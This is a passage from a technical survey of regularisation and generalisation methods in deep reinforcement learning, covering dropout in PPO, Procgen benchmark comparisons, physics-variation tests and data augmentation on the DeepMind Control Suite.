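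Their clearest result is in CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, with a maximum score of 200. In training, the pole's length varied from 0.45 to 0.55 and the force of each push from 7 to 13. An ordinary agent failed at most other lengths, while the agent with the bottleneck coped with almost all lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and forces from 1 to 40. It also scored over 195 with forces of 80 and 160 and lengths up to 6.8, which is extrapolation to more than twelve times the trained values. (A longer pole falls more slowly, so the greatest lengths may be less difficult than they sound, and Lu and colleagues don't give the ordinary agent's scores there.)

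The gains were smaller for more complex bodies. A simulated cheetah trained with torso densities of 750 to 1,000 performed worse outside that range with or without the bottleneck, but the bottleneck helped at low densities. For a simulated humanoid with altered mass and joint damping, the best β raised the average test reward by about 30 per cent.

Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen β by its performance in the test settings. They plot test reward against β and report the best value. In CartPole, a slightly stronger penalty sharply reduced the number of successful settings, so someone who did not know the test settings in advance could easily miss the right value. Lu and colleagues also say that their method generalised better than weight decay and dropout, but they report no scores for either. Their maze experiment measures learning speed instead, since the agents trained further in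 the new maze. The bottleneck roughly halved the time they needed to learn it.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Bertran and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap to the features the actor uses. The less information those features carry about the training levels, the tighter the bound. On this account, the actor's features should not encode which level it is in. IBAC removes this information only indirectly, by discarding part of all the information in the agent's observations, including useful details.

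A robot with a heavier arm, by contrast, may need to know its context. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) therefore minimises

−I(Z; C) + β·I(Z; O)

so that the code Z keeps information about the context C and discards the rest of the observation O. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers contexts in which a control may work in reverse. It argues that a constrained network trained to predict the physics will tend to keep that fact and compress lesser variations, without any information penalty. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies the idea to agents that copy demonstrations, with a bound that depends on how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task.

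### Keeping the same mask

Hausknecht and Wagener solve the ratio problem more simply than SNI does. Their "consistent dropout" saves the random mask *m* used for each action and applies it again when the update reaches that action. To justify this, they treat the mask as part of what the policy chooses:

log π(a, m|s) = log p(m) + log π(a|s, m)

The probability of a mask, p(m), does not depend on the weights, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of log π(a|s, m) is therefore correct on average, provided m is the mask the agent acted with. Averaging over many masks would also be correct in principle, but even 100 masks per update left too much noise for stable learning.

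Before testing this fix, they checked whether the problem was specific to one program by adding ordinary dropout to three widely used RL libraries and training a simulated cheetah. In Tianshou, all sixteen PPO runs with dropout failed with invalid numbers. In RLlib, two of six PPO runs became unstable. In Stable-Baselines3, every run finished, but dropout reduced PPO's performance by 21 per cent on average. The harm Igl and colleagues described is therefore well reproduced outside their code.

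The next table shows PPO's training performance with dropout as a fraction of its performance without dropout.

| Task | New masks, dropout 0.1 | Saved masks, dropout 0.1 | New masks, dropout 0.5 | Saved masks, dropout 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Hopper | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Walker2d | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| BeamRider | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
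| Breakout | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.10 |

Saved masks helped a lot on the first three tasks, which involve simulated bodies, but their benefit on the Atari games was smaller and less consistent. Part of the advantage may come from a rule that stops updates once the policy has changed too much. Hausknecht and Wagener had to turn this rule off for ordinary dropout, because the mismatched masks triggered it at once and the agent learned nothing. In the Atari games, saved masks could also leave too little randomness in the policy's actions, and the extra randomness from mismatched masks sometimes helped.

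Even with saved masks, agents with dropout did slightly worse on average than agents without it. Hausknecht and Wagener expected this because they trained and tested in the same environments. They left open whether consistent dropout improves generalisation.

### Switching dropout off before acting

Mohamad and colleagues tested PPO with dropout on new levels and found the improvement on Procgen described in the previous section. Their agents act without dropout but update with it, so PPO clips r + δ instead of the true ratio r, where δ is the error dropout introduces. Suppose the upper clipping limit is 1.2. If δ is 0.1, the true ratio cannot rise above 1.1, which only slows learning. If δ is −0.1, the true ratio can rise to 1.3, and larger negative errors can let the policy change so much in one round that it collapses.

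Batch normalisation causes the same mismatch in another way. The agent acts with moving averages, which lag behind the batch statistics used for updates. The lag grows as the agent improves and reaches unfamiliar parts of the game. In one run, the measured mismatch rose with the reward until the reward suddenly collapsed. In 2019, Igl and colleagues explained how batch normalisation harms PPO. Mohamad and colleagues later gave much the same explanation and called it the first.

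The correction ends each round of updates with dropout or batch normalisation in the same mode the agent will use when acting. It differs from earlier remedies mainly in when the noise is present.

| Method | While acting | While updating |
|---|---|---|
| Selective noise injection | Noise suspended | Noisy and noise-free gradients mixed |
| Consistent dropout | Random mask, saved | Same mask |
| Mohamad and colleagues' correction | No dropout | Dropout first, then none |

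Mohamad and colleagues' best evidence about generalisation comes from a task in which the agent searches a large image of human tissue for a given patch. Overfitting is much stronger in this task than in their Procgen games. Corrected dropout raised scores on both training and unseen images and narrowed the gap between them. However, dropout usually worked best when it was off for most of each round, so an agent may be able to use only a small amount of noise. They did not compare their correction with SNI or saved masks.

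### Dropout for faster learning

Dropout can also serve a purpose unrelated to overfitting. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced DroQ, an off-policy algorithm that aims to learn from less experience with less computation. It uses dropout in the networks that estimate the value of each action, but not in the policy. Its updates don't use a ratio between an old and a new policy, so the noise can't distort one. The noise enters the value estimates, where SNI would remove it, but DroQ takes the lowest of several estimates as its training target, which counters the usual overestimation. DroQ needs only a few value networks for this, whereas an earlier algorithm, REDQ, needed a large set.

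*Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) tested whether DroQ also generalises better. Its agents choose scientific measurements one at a time, and the score estimates how much information the measurements yield. In one task, agents trained to locate two hidden objects were tested on locating one, three, four or five. DroQ clearly beat REDQ with one object, scoring 6.37 to 6.28, but their scores were otherwise nearly equal.

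In the other task, the agent learns about a person's preferences by asking them to compare baskets of goods. DroQ scored 14.09 to REDQ's 13.78 under the statistical model used in training, and 12.68 to 12.34 when a parameter of that model doubled. DroQ led by about 0.3 in both cases, so it had learned the task better but lost about as much as REDQ when the model changed. Barlas and Salako credit dropout for the lead, but DroQ also adds layer normalisation, and they did not test the two separately. Only very small dropout probabilities worked well.

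## Comparisons across the sixteen Procgen games

A regulariser that works in one game may fail in another. Igl and colleagues' information bottleneck, for example, helped in CoinRun but did badly in most of the other games it was tried on. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced a broader test, the Procgen suite of sixteen games, which includes CoinRun.

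### Levels and training budgets

All sixteen games use the same fifteen actions and show the agent a 64×64-pixel colour image. In BigFish, the player is a small fish that grows by eating smaller ones. In Plunder, the player fires cannonballs at enemy ships and must spare friendly ones. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys in a maze to reach a gem behind locks.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend two protocols. In the easy one, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps, which takes about 3 GPU-hours. In the hard one, it trains on 500 harder levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 GPU-hours. The test levels come from the generator's full range, so they rarely include a training level.

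CoinRun was typical in requiring many training levels. PPO agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another experiment, the agent always played the same levels in the same order, roughly as in an Atari game. It became competent at the first several levels of most games, but when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, they found from its scores that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

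### One score from sixteen games

A coin in CoinRun is worth 10 points and a good game of StarPilot about 60, so raw scores cannot simply be averaged. Cobbe and colleagues rescale each return R to

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_min is the score of an agent trained with its images blanked out, so a normalised score of 0 means an agent does no better than one that can't see the game. R_max is the highest achievable score, except in StarPilot and FruitBot, where it is PPO's score after 8 billion steps.

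In easy BigFish, R_min is 1 and R_max is 40, so PPO's test score of 3.7 normalises to (3.7 − 1)/39 = 0.07. IDAAC, a method described below, scored 18.5, which normalises to 17.5/39 = 0.45.

Many papers divide by PPO's score instead, which puts IDAAC's result in BigFish at 500 per cent of PPO's. The two scales can make the same result look very different. In Heist, PPO scored 2.5 and IDAAC 3.5, a gain of 40 per cent on the second scale. But a blind agent also scores 3.5, so on the first scale PPO scored −0.15 and IDAAC 0.

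### How the remedies work

**Augmentation chosen during training.** The obvious way to use altered images is to feed them straight into PPO's update. Raileanu and colleagues point out that this distorts the ratio between the new and old policies, much as a changed dropout mask does, because the agent chose its action after seeing the original image. Their method, DrAC, leaves PPO's own objective alone and adds two penalties:

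KL[ π(a|s) ‖ π(a|f(s)) ] + (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

Here f(s) is the altered image. The first term penalises a change in the policy and the second a change in the estimated return.

UCB-DrAC also picks the alteration, from a list of eight that includes cropping, rotation and colour changes. It chooses the one with the highest value of

Q(f) + c·√(log t / N(f))

where Q(f) is the average recent return after updates with f, N(f) the number of times the method has used f, t the number of updates so far, and c = 0.1. Suppose that after 100 updates the agent has used cropping 60 times, with a recent average of 10.00, and colour changes 10 times, with 9.98. The totals are 10.03 and 10.05, so it tries colour changes next. These returns come from the training levels, so the method does not need to see the test levels.

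**Mixed observations.** *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (2020) introduces mixreg, a method that trains the network on blends of two observations and blends their training targets in the same proportion. If one screen has a target value of 10 and another has 0, a blend of 70 per cent of the first and 30 per cent of the second gets a target of 7. This encourages the network's output to change steadily between one observation and another.

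**Hiding elapsed time.** *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of the game Ninja that open with the same situation on different backgrounds. PPO finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The right first move is the same in both, but with a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, the returns are 9.76 and 9.51. The opening view does not show how long the level is, so estimating its value accurately requires identifying the level, perhaps by its background. If the policy and the value estimate share a network, the policy also receives these level-specific features.

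IDAAC therefore uses separate networks. Earlier attempts to separate them had mostly failed, because the policy network learned too little from its own noisy updates. Raileanu and Fergus give it a second job, predicting the advantage of each action, which depends less on the length of the level than the value does. They also train a discriminator to guess which of two observations came first in an episode, and train the policy's features to confuse it. If D is the discriminator's probability that the first observation came earlier, the penalty on the features is

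−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D)

It is lowest, at 0.69, when D is 0.5 and the discriminator is only guessing. At D = 0.9 it rises to 1.20.

In *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and colleagues (2022) place the network's final features in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of possible futures in a game also multiplies with every decision, so hyperbolic space can represent their branching in few dimensions. Training in this space was unstable until they constrained the scale of the network's layers. They report benefits in nearly all the Procgen games.

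**A penalty on wiggly policies.** Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, also blend pairs of observations, but they set no target for the blends. They record how the policy's action probabilities change along the path from one observation to the other, fit a polynomial to the result, and penalise

Σₖ k·|cₖ|

where cₖ is the coefficient of the k-th Chebyshev polynomial, a standard building block of degree k. A policy with c₁ = 0.3 and no higher terms has a penalty of 0.3. One with c₁ = 0.1 and c₃ = 0.2 has a penalty of 0.7, because its output bends more along the way. Zhang and colleagues apply this only to the policy, since a good value estimate may need to change suddenly, at the edge of a cliff for instance.

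### Test scores

Raileanu and Fergus ran several of these methods under the easy protocol, with ten runs per game. They included two that are not regularisers: prioritised level replay, which chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them, and phasic policy gradient (PPG), which trains the policy and the value estimate in partly separate phases. The scores from 0 to 1 in the table come from applying Cobbe and colleagues' constants to the published average for each game.

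| Remedy | Protocol | PPO, test | Remedy, test | Published % of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixreg | 16 easy games, 200 levels, 25M steps | 0.31 | 0.37 | 114.6 |
| UCB-DrAC | Same | 0.31 | 0.39 | 139.7 |
| Prioritised level replay | Same | 0.31 | 0.41 | 128.3 |
| PPG | Same | 0.31 | 0.45 | 152.2 |
| IDAAC without the time penalty | Same | 0.31 | 0.48 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | Same | 0.31 | 0.50 | 163.7 |
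| Polynomial penalty | 4 hard games, 500 levels, 50M steps (FruitBot 100M) | Curves only | Curves only | Not reported |

UCB-DrAC is ahead of prioritised level replay when scores are divided by PPO's, but behind it on the other scale. Dividing by PPO's score gives a lot of weight to games where PPO scored almost nothing. In Dodgeball, for example, UCB-DrAC raised the score from 1.6 to 4.2 out of a possible 19. Its median across games was only 118.5 per cent of PPO's.

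IDAAC's lead is also concentrated in two games. It scored 5.0 times as much as PPO in BigFish and 4.5 times as much in Plunder, but averaged only 1.3 times as much in the other fourteen games. The time penalty, meant to hide which level the agent is in, added 1.4 percentage points, well within the standard deviation of about 6. Nearly all the benefit came from the separate networks and the advantage prediction. Test scores were lower when Raileanu and Fergus had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage, or when they added advantage prediction to a single shared network.

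They also found that PPO agents trained on more levels estimate values less accurately and play new levels better. This fits their explanation but only weakly supports it, because training on more levels would make values harder to fit and improve generalisation whether or not one caused the other.

Much of UCB-DrAC's gain comes from cropping. Raileanu and colleagues found that cropping was the best alteration in nine of the sixteen games. An agent that always used it reached 132.7 per cent of PPO's score, compared with 103.4 per cent for one that chose alterations at random. Rotation worked best in CaveFlyer, which is consistent with the rotational symmetry that Weissenbacher and colleagues exploited in that game, but the best alteration is harder to predict in other games. Ninja and Jumper are both platform games, yet colour changes worked best in one and random filters in the other.

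DrAC's penalties also matter. With the best alteration for each game, DrAC reached 138.1 per cent, compared with 131.3 per cent for PPO trained directly on the altered images. In Chaser, Miner and StarPilot, training directly on greyscale or randomly filtered images made the agent much worse than plain PPO.

Most of the original mixreg experiments used six games with large generalisation gaps. Raileanu and Fergus's results suggest that this choice of games did not exaggerate the method's benefit. In their tests, mixreg beat PPO by about 14 per cent on average in those six games and by more in BigFish and Chaser, which were not among them.

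Zhang and colleagues' curves for the polynomial penalty, from three runs per game, end above PPO's in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot. In Jumper, the agent mainly learned faster. The penalty favours simple solutions, which does not help when the simple solution will fail. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this weakness with images that each join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digit is easier to learn. The network classified 99.90 per cent of the joined images correctly with the penalty and 99.85 per cent without it. When the digits were random, the figures were 47.95 and 48.05 per cent.

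### Better learning and smaller gaps

The per-game scores make it possible to separate better learning of the training levels from smaller losses on new ones. (The gaps in the table come from unrounded scores.)

| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| PPG | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

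PPG's improvement in test scores came entirely from better learning on the training levels, and its gap between training and test scores was wider than PPO's. This is to be expected, because PPG was designed to learn from less experience. IDAAC improved training scores and also narrowed the gap. Of its 0.20 gain on new levels, about 0.11 matches a gain in training and the remaining 0.09 comes from the narrower gap. UCB-DrAC's gain was smaller and came mostly from a narrower gap.

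In Maze, PPO scored 9.1 in training and 5.5 on new levels, while IDAAC scored 6.4 and 5.6. IDAAC's gap was much smaller almost entirely because its training score was lower.

### Wider networks and pooled features

Cobbe and colleagues compared four networks on the hard protocol. Three were versions of IMPALA with one, two and four times the usual number of channels, so the wider two had roughly 4 and 16 times as many weights as the first. The fourth was the small NatureCNN. After training on 500 levels, wider networks did better on new levels, and they also learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited. NatureCNN almost completely failed to train. Size therefore helps with learning in general, but the published curves do not show how much it improves generalisation beyond that.

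How the network passes its image features to the final layers also matters. For a 64×64-pixel image, IMPALA's convolutions produce an 8×8 grid of cells with C features each. IMPALA flattens this grid into one list, so the next layer has a separate weight for every feature in every cell. Impoola, which Trumpp and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead averages each feature over the grid, so the next layer receives only C numbers.

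Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, compared the two designs at different image sizes. With images of R×R pixels and 256 units in the next layer, flattening requires about

256 · (R/8)² · C

weights, while pooling requires 256·C. At 96×96 pixels and three times the usual width, C is 96. The flattened layer then has 3.5 million weights, 80 per cent of the network's total, and the pooled one has about 25,000.

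Pooling likely helps partly because averaging gives an enemy the same effect wherever it appears on the screen, while a flattened layer has to learn that effect separately for each position. The network can still use relative positions. Each cell in the grid draws on an area 141 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image, so the convolutions can encode how objects relate before averaging discards their coordinates.

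Pooling also limits how much information reaches the next layer, and a separate experiment supports this second explanation. Trumpp and colleagues kept the flattened design but cut the next layer from 256 units to 50. Training scores fell and test scores rose, as expected from a regulariser. A fourth block of convolutions, which shrinks the grid before flattening, helped even more at 96×96 pixels.

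At the standard resolution, the flattened design often does better in CoinRun, Jumper, Ninja and CaveFlyer. In these games, the view follows the character and keeps it in the centre of the image, so a cell's position on the screen is also its position relative to the character. This may be why separate weights for each position do less harm there, just as coordinates relative to the player helped Derstroff and colleagues' agents.

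### Sharper images

Most deep RL agents receive small, blurred images because early hardware could not handle larger ones. Trumpp and colleagues rebuilt Procgen to draw the same scene at any resolution, then trained plain PPO agents at sizes from 48×48 to 112×112 pixels. The field of view stayed the same, so larger images added only detail. They report the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

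IMPALA's best test score on the easy protocol was 0.527, at 80×80 pixels, and the wider network contributed more to it than the higher resolution did. Larger images lowered the score. Impoola's scores kept rising with resolution and reached 0.674 at 112×112, which was 28 per cent above IMPALA's best and 18 per cent above the score of a narrower Impoola network at the standard 64×64.

Much of this improvement comes from better generalisation. Most agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels at every resolution, which left little room for better learning. For the widest Impoola network, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels shrank from about 0.30 at 48×48 to 0.23 at 112×112. Resolution made less difference when agents trained on unlimited levels.

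The score of 0.674 is the highest test score on the full easy suite among the methods discussed so far, as of 2026. A fair comparison with IDAAC needs the same kind of average, taken over the middle eight of each method's own sixteen game scores. That average is 0.56 for IDAAC and 0.29 for PPO in the same study. Trumpp and colleagues' best IMPALA agent, also trained with plain PPO, scored 0.527. A wider network and a different set-up therefore brought PPO close to IDAAC without any special regulariser. The comparison is approximate, because Trumpp and colleagues pooled individual runs before averaging and used a different discount factor, but it suggests that the 2020 and 2021 methods improved scores partly by compensating for a small network. None of these studies added IDAAC's changes or UCB-DrAC's penalties to a wide Impoola agent, so it is unclear how much they would still help.

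Higher-resolution images helped both designs on the hard protocol, where agents had more room to improve. Trumpp and colleagues trained for 100 million steps on this protocol, but they give the number of training levels as 500 in one place and 1,000 in another. In hard StarPilot, the only game they tested at still higher resolutions, Impoola kept improving up to 224×224 pixels. Training takes about 2.7 times as long at 112×112 as at 64×64.

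### What won the 2020 competition

A public competition at NeurIPS 2020 used Procgen to test what people could achieve with limited training and computing time. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The organisers trained each finalist's code on the sixteen public games and four secret ones for 8 million steps, with at most two hours on a single GPU. One track allowed unlimited training levels and the other only 200. Each score is the best of three trials.

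| Entry | Algorithm | Unlimited levels | 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Research Institute (1st) | PPG | 0.768 | 0.608 |
| Microsoft Research (2nd) | PPO | 0.670 | 0.529 |
| "ttom" (4th) | PPO | 0.639 | 0.494 |
| João Schapke (8th) | P3O | 0.734 | 0.445 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.370 | 0.200 |

The places are those on the 200-level track. The winner led the baseline by 0.41 on that track and by 0.40 with unlimited levels, so almost all its advantage was present when memorising levels was not a concern. Restricting the levels lowered the winner's score by 0.16 and the baseline's by 0.17. The comparison is less exact because teams could enter different code in the two tracks, but the winning entry seems to have won mainly by learning faster. Fast learning is not enough by itself, since Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200.

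Some of the leading entries used regularisers, but as secondary components. The winners shifted images at random and used dropout with probability 0.1, but they applied both only in PPG's auxiliary phase, which mainly trains the value estimate. This keeps the noise out of the policy updates, which dropout had disrupted in earlier PPO experiments. The winners also say that reward normalisation had a large effect.

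The Microsoft team more than doubled the baseline's score using ordinary PPO with weight decay of 0.00001 and a long search for good settings. It found that augmentation, batch normalisation and dropout did not help. The fourth-placed entrant gained most from doubling the network's width, and gained further from average pooling, five years before Impoola. Mohanty and colleagues note that almost every finalist gained a lot from tuning, and that augmentation sometimes added little once the network and settings were good.

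### Game by game

The next table again uses Raileanu and Fergus's test scores under the easy protocol. Its outer columns show each game's constants for playing without observations and for the best achievable score.

| Game | Blind | PPO | mixreg | UCB-DrAC | PPG | IDAAC | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 18.5 | 40 |
| Plunder | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 23.3 | 30 |
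| Chaser | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 13 |
| Leaper | 3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| Jumper | 3 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 19 |
| Maze | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |

All four methods beat PPO in BigFish, Plunder, Chaser, StarPilot, BossFight and Ninja. These are the most repeatable gains, although much of the gain in Plunder comes from better learning on the training levels, where PPO scored only 6.1 and IDAAC scored 24.6.

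Other gains depend on the method. PPG and IDAAC helped in Leaper, while UCB-DrAC did not. In CaveFlyer, PPG scored 7.0, the best of the four, while IDAAC did no better than PPO, which scored 5.1. In Climber, PPG learned the training levels as well as IDAAC, scoring 10.2, but scored only 2.8 on new ones, barely more than an agent that cannot see the screen. CoinRun and FruitBot leave little room for improvement, since PPO already scores 8.6 out of 10 in CoinRun and 26.2 out of about 32 in FruitBot.

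All four methods did poorly in Jumper, Dodgeball, Maze and Heist, and in Heist none of them beat an agent that cannot see the screen. The problem in Dodgeball may just be the network, because Horsch and colleagues' sparse attention did far better there, though its scores in Maze and Heist stayed low.

Maze and Heist both require the agent to find a route through an unfamiliar maze, and neither recolouring the image nor hiding the time teaches it to do that. Low image resolution may be part of the problem. Procgen's largest mazes are 25 cells across, so each cell is at most two and a half pixels wide in a 64×64 image. Trumpp and colleagues found that Maze, Heist, Dodgeball and StarPilot were among the games that gained most from sharper images, while Jumper, CoinRun and Chaser gained little. Jumper is therefore the game where neither the regularisers nor the sharper images made much difference.

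### Combining skills in Avalon

A new Procgen level requires the same skills as the training levels. Albrecht and colleagues (2022) designed *Avalon* to test whether agents can also combine skills. Agents must find food and avoid hazards in generated three-dimensional worlds. The twenty tasks share the same rewards, physics and actions, and differ only in the world. Some require a single skill, such as throwing or climbing, while others, such as hunting or finding a way across difficult terrain, require several. Standard RL agents made progress on most tasks but remained far below human players.

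## Comparisons where the shift is known: physics settings and visual changes

A new Procgen level changes the layout, textures and object positions together, so a lower score doesn't show which change caused it. Other benchmarks let the experimenter choose what changes and by how much.

### Changing the physics of six control tasks

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the physics of six standard tasks. Four of the tasks are balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and swinging up two kinds of pendulum. In the other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated robot must travel 20 metres. The agent receives positions and speeds as numbers, so there are no images to overfit to.

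Each task has three versions. The settings for HalfCheetah are typical:

| Setting | Fixed | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

In the extreme version, every setting lies outside its range in the random version. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random one and fail in the extreme one.

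Their interpolation score is the percentage of successful episodes when an agent trains and tests on the random version. Their extrapolation score combines three success rates, where the arrow runs from the training version to the test version:

∛( p(fixed→random) · p(fixed→extreme) · p(random→extreme) )

Rates of 90, 10 and 70 per cent would give a score of about 40, well below the ordinary average of 57, so one low rate lowers the score a lot. Two of the three rates come from agents that trained on a single setting. The score therefore reflects both the effect of training without variation and the ability to generalise beyond the variation seen in training.

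Packer and colleagues compared two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C), with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt updates the policy using only the episodes with the lowest rewards, so that the agent trains for the hardest physics settings. RL² gives a network with memory its own past actions and rewards, so that it can work out the physics as it acts. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

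| Algorithm | Network | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | No memory | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | No memory | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | No memory | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | No memory | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| A2C | Memory | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Memory | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| RL² with A2C | Memory | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
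| RL² with PPO | Memory | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

The paper's main conclusion is that the plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones. Plain A2C had the highest extrapolation score, but EPOpt with PPO beat plain PPO on both measures and had the best interpolation score. Its advantage came from Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the three tasks where the agent chooses a continuous force rather than one of a few actions. In Hopper, plain PPO scored 85.5 per cent on the fixed version, 39.7 on interpolation and 10.4 on extrapolation. EPOpt nearly doubled the interpolation score. On the other three tasks, EPOpt made PPO generalise worse.

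Most of the specialised methods' low scores reflect a failure to learn. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of episodes on the fixed version, so its test scores say almost nothing about generalisation. PPO also learned badly with the memory network when RL² was not involved, so the network may be to blame for much of RL²'s result. When RL² with A2C did learn a task, Pendulum, it reached 99.8 per cent on interpolation and 81.8 on extrapolation. (It also had a practice episode in each test environment, which the plain agents had no way of using.)

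The tuning may have put EPOpt at a disadvantage. Packer and colleagues searched over learning rates and similar settings for every algorithm, but they fixed EPOpt's schedule in advance. It used all 100 episodes in each of the first 100 rounds, then only the worst tenth in each later round. If the budget of 15,000 episodes counts every episode played, only the last 50 rounds used the worst-case selection that defines the method.

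The tasks are also small, with two or three adjustable settings each, and only two specialised methods were tested. Neither was among the regularisers tried in CoinRun, and Lu and colleagues' bottleneck for changed physics came two years later. The safest finding is that A2C, without any special method, did nearly as well across a range of physics as it did on one fixed setting, provided it had trained on that range.

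### New colours and backgrounds for the same bodies

For visual changes, the usual starting point is the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that walk, balance or handle objects, with a maximum return of 1,000. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) turned it into a test of generalisation. The agent trains with one fixed appearance and is then tested with a different appearance but the same physics. Two of the test sets change the colours of the body, floor and background, one mildly and one strongly. A third replaces the sky with a video, and a fourth replaces the floor as well.

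*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) keeps changing the camera position, background and colours together during an episode, at an intensity the experimenter sets. It was designed because the original suite is a poor proxy for a real robot learning from a camera. Combining the changes makes it better for measuring overall robustness than for finding the cause of a failure.

### Augmenting only part of the learning process

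Two methods developed on these tests, SODA and SVEA, use altered images without letting them into every part of training. Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy alongside a network Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s*. The training target for Q depends on its own estimate for the next state:

q = r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values the next state at 10. The target is then 10.9. If the network sees altered copies of the next image, it might estimate 8 for one copy and 13 for another, so it would be trained towards 8.9 or 13.9 even though nothing about the game has changed.

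SVEA keeps the next image unaltered, as Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, explain. The network has to predict the same target from both the original image *s* and an altered copy f(s):

½·(Q(s, a) − q)² + ½·(Q(f(s), a) − q)²

The policy trains only on original images. It benefits from the altered ones indirectly, because it shares its image-processing layers with Q.

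SODA, Hansen and Wang's earlier method, separates altered images from reinforcement learning even further by using only original images for reinforcement learning. In a second task, the shared layers turn an altered image into a code, and a small network uses it to predict the code of the original image. A slowly updated copy of the encoding network produces the original's code. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted code and the original's code after both are scaled to length 1, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles.

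SVEA computes its target from unaltered images, which seems to improve the test score. On a walking task with strong colour changes, SVEA scored 833 in training and 760 at test. When Hansen and colleagues also altered the images used to compute the target, it scored 872 in training and 605 at test. The test scores varied by almost 150 points between runs, though, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

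### Matching the augmentation to the change

Hansen and colleagues tried two strong augmentations. Random convolution, which Lee and colleagues used in CoinRun, mostly changes colours across the whole image and resembles a test with new colours. Random overlay blends the image in equal parts with an unrelated photograph, which is closer to a test with video backgrounds.

The walking task is a convenient example for comparison. The baseline, DrQ, is SAC with small random shifts of the image, and all these versions of SVEA also use these shifts.

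| Training images | New colours | Change from baseline | Video background | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 520 | | 682 | |
| SVEA, random convolution | 760 | +240 | 612 | −70 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 749 | +229 | 819 | +137 |

In this task, convolution helped a great deal with the change it resembles but not with video backgrounds, where the average score fell by 70 points. That drop could be chance, since scores varied by 89 to 144 points across five runs, but the average also fell in a second task, standing, from 873 to 795. Convolution did help with video backgrounds in the other three tasks, but it scored lower than overlays in all five.

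The overlay result is less expected. Overlays look nothing like a recoloured floor, yet they worked almost as well for new colours as convolution did. Averaging the published scores over the five tasks gives the same pattern for both methods:

| Method | New colours | Video sky | Video sky and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| SODA, convolution | 850 | 583 | Not reported |
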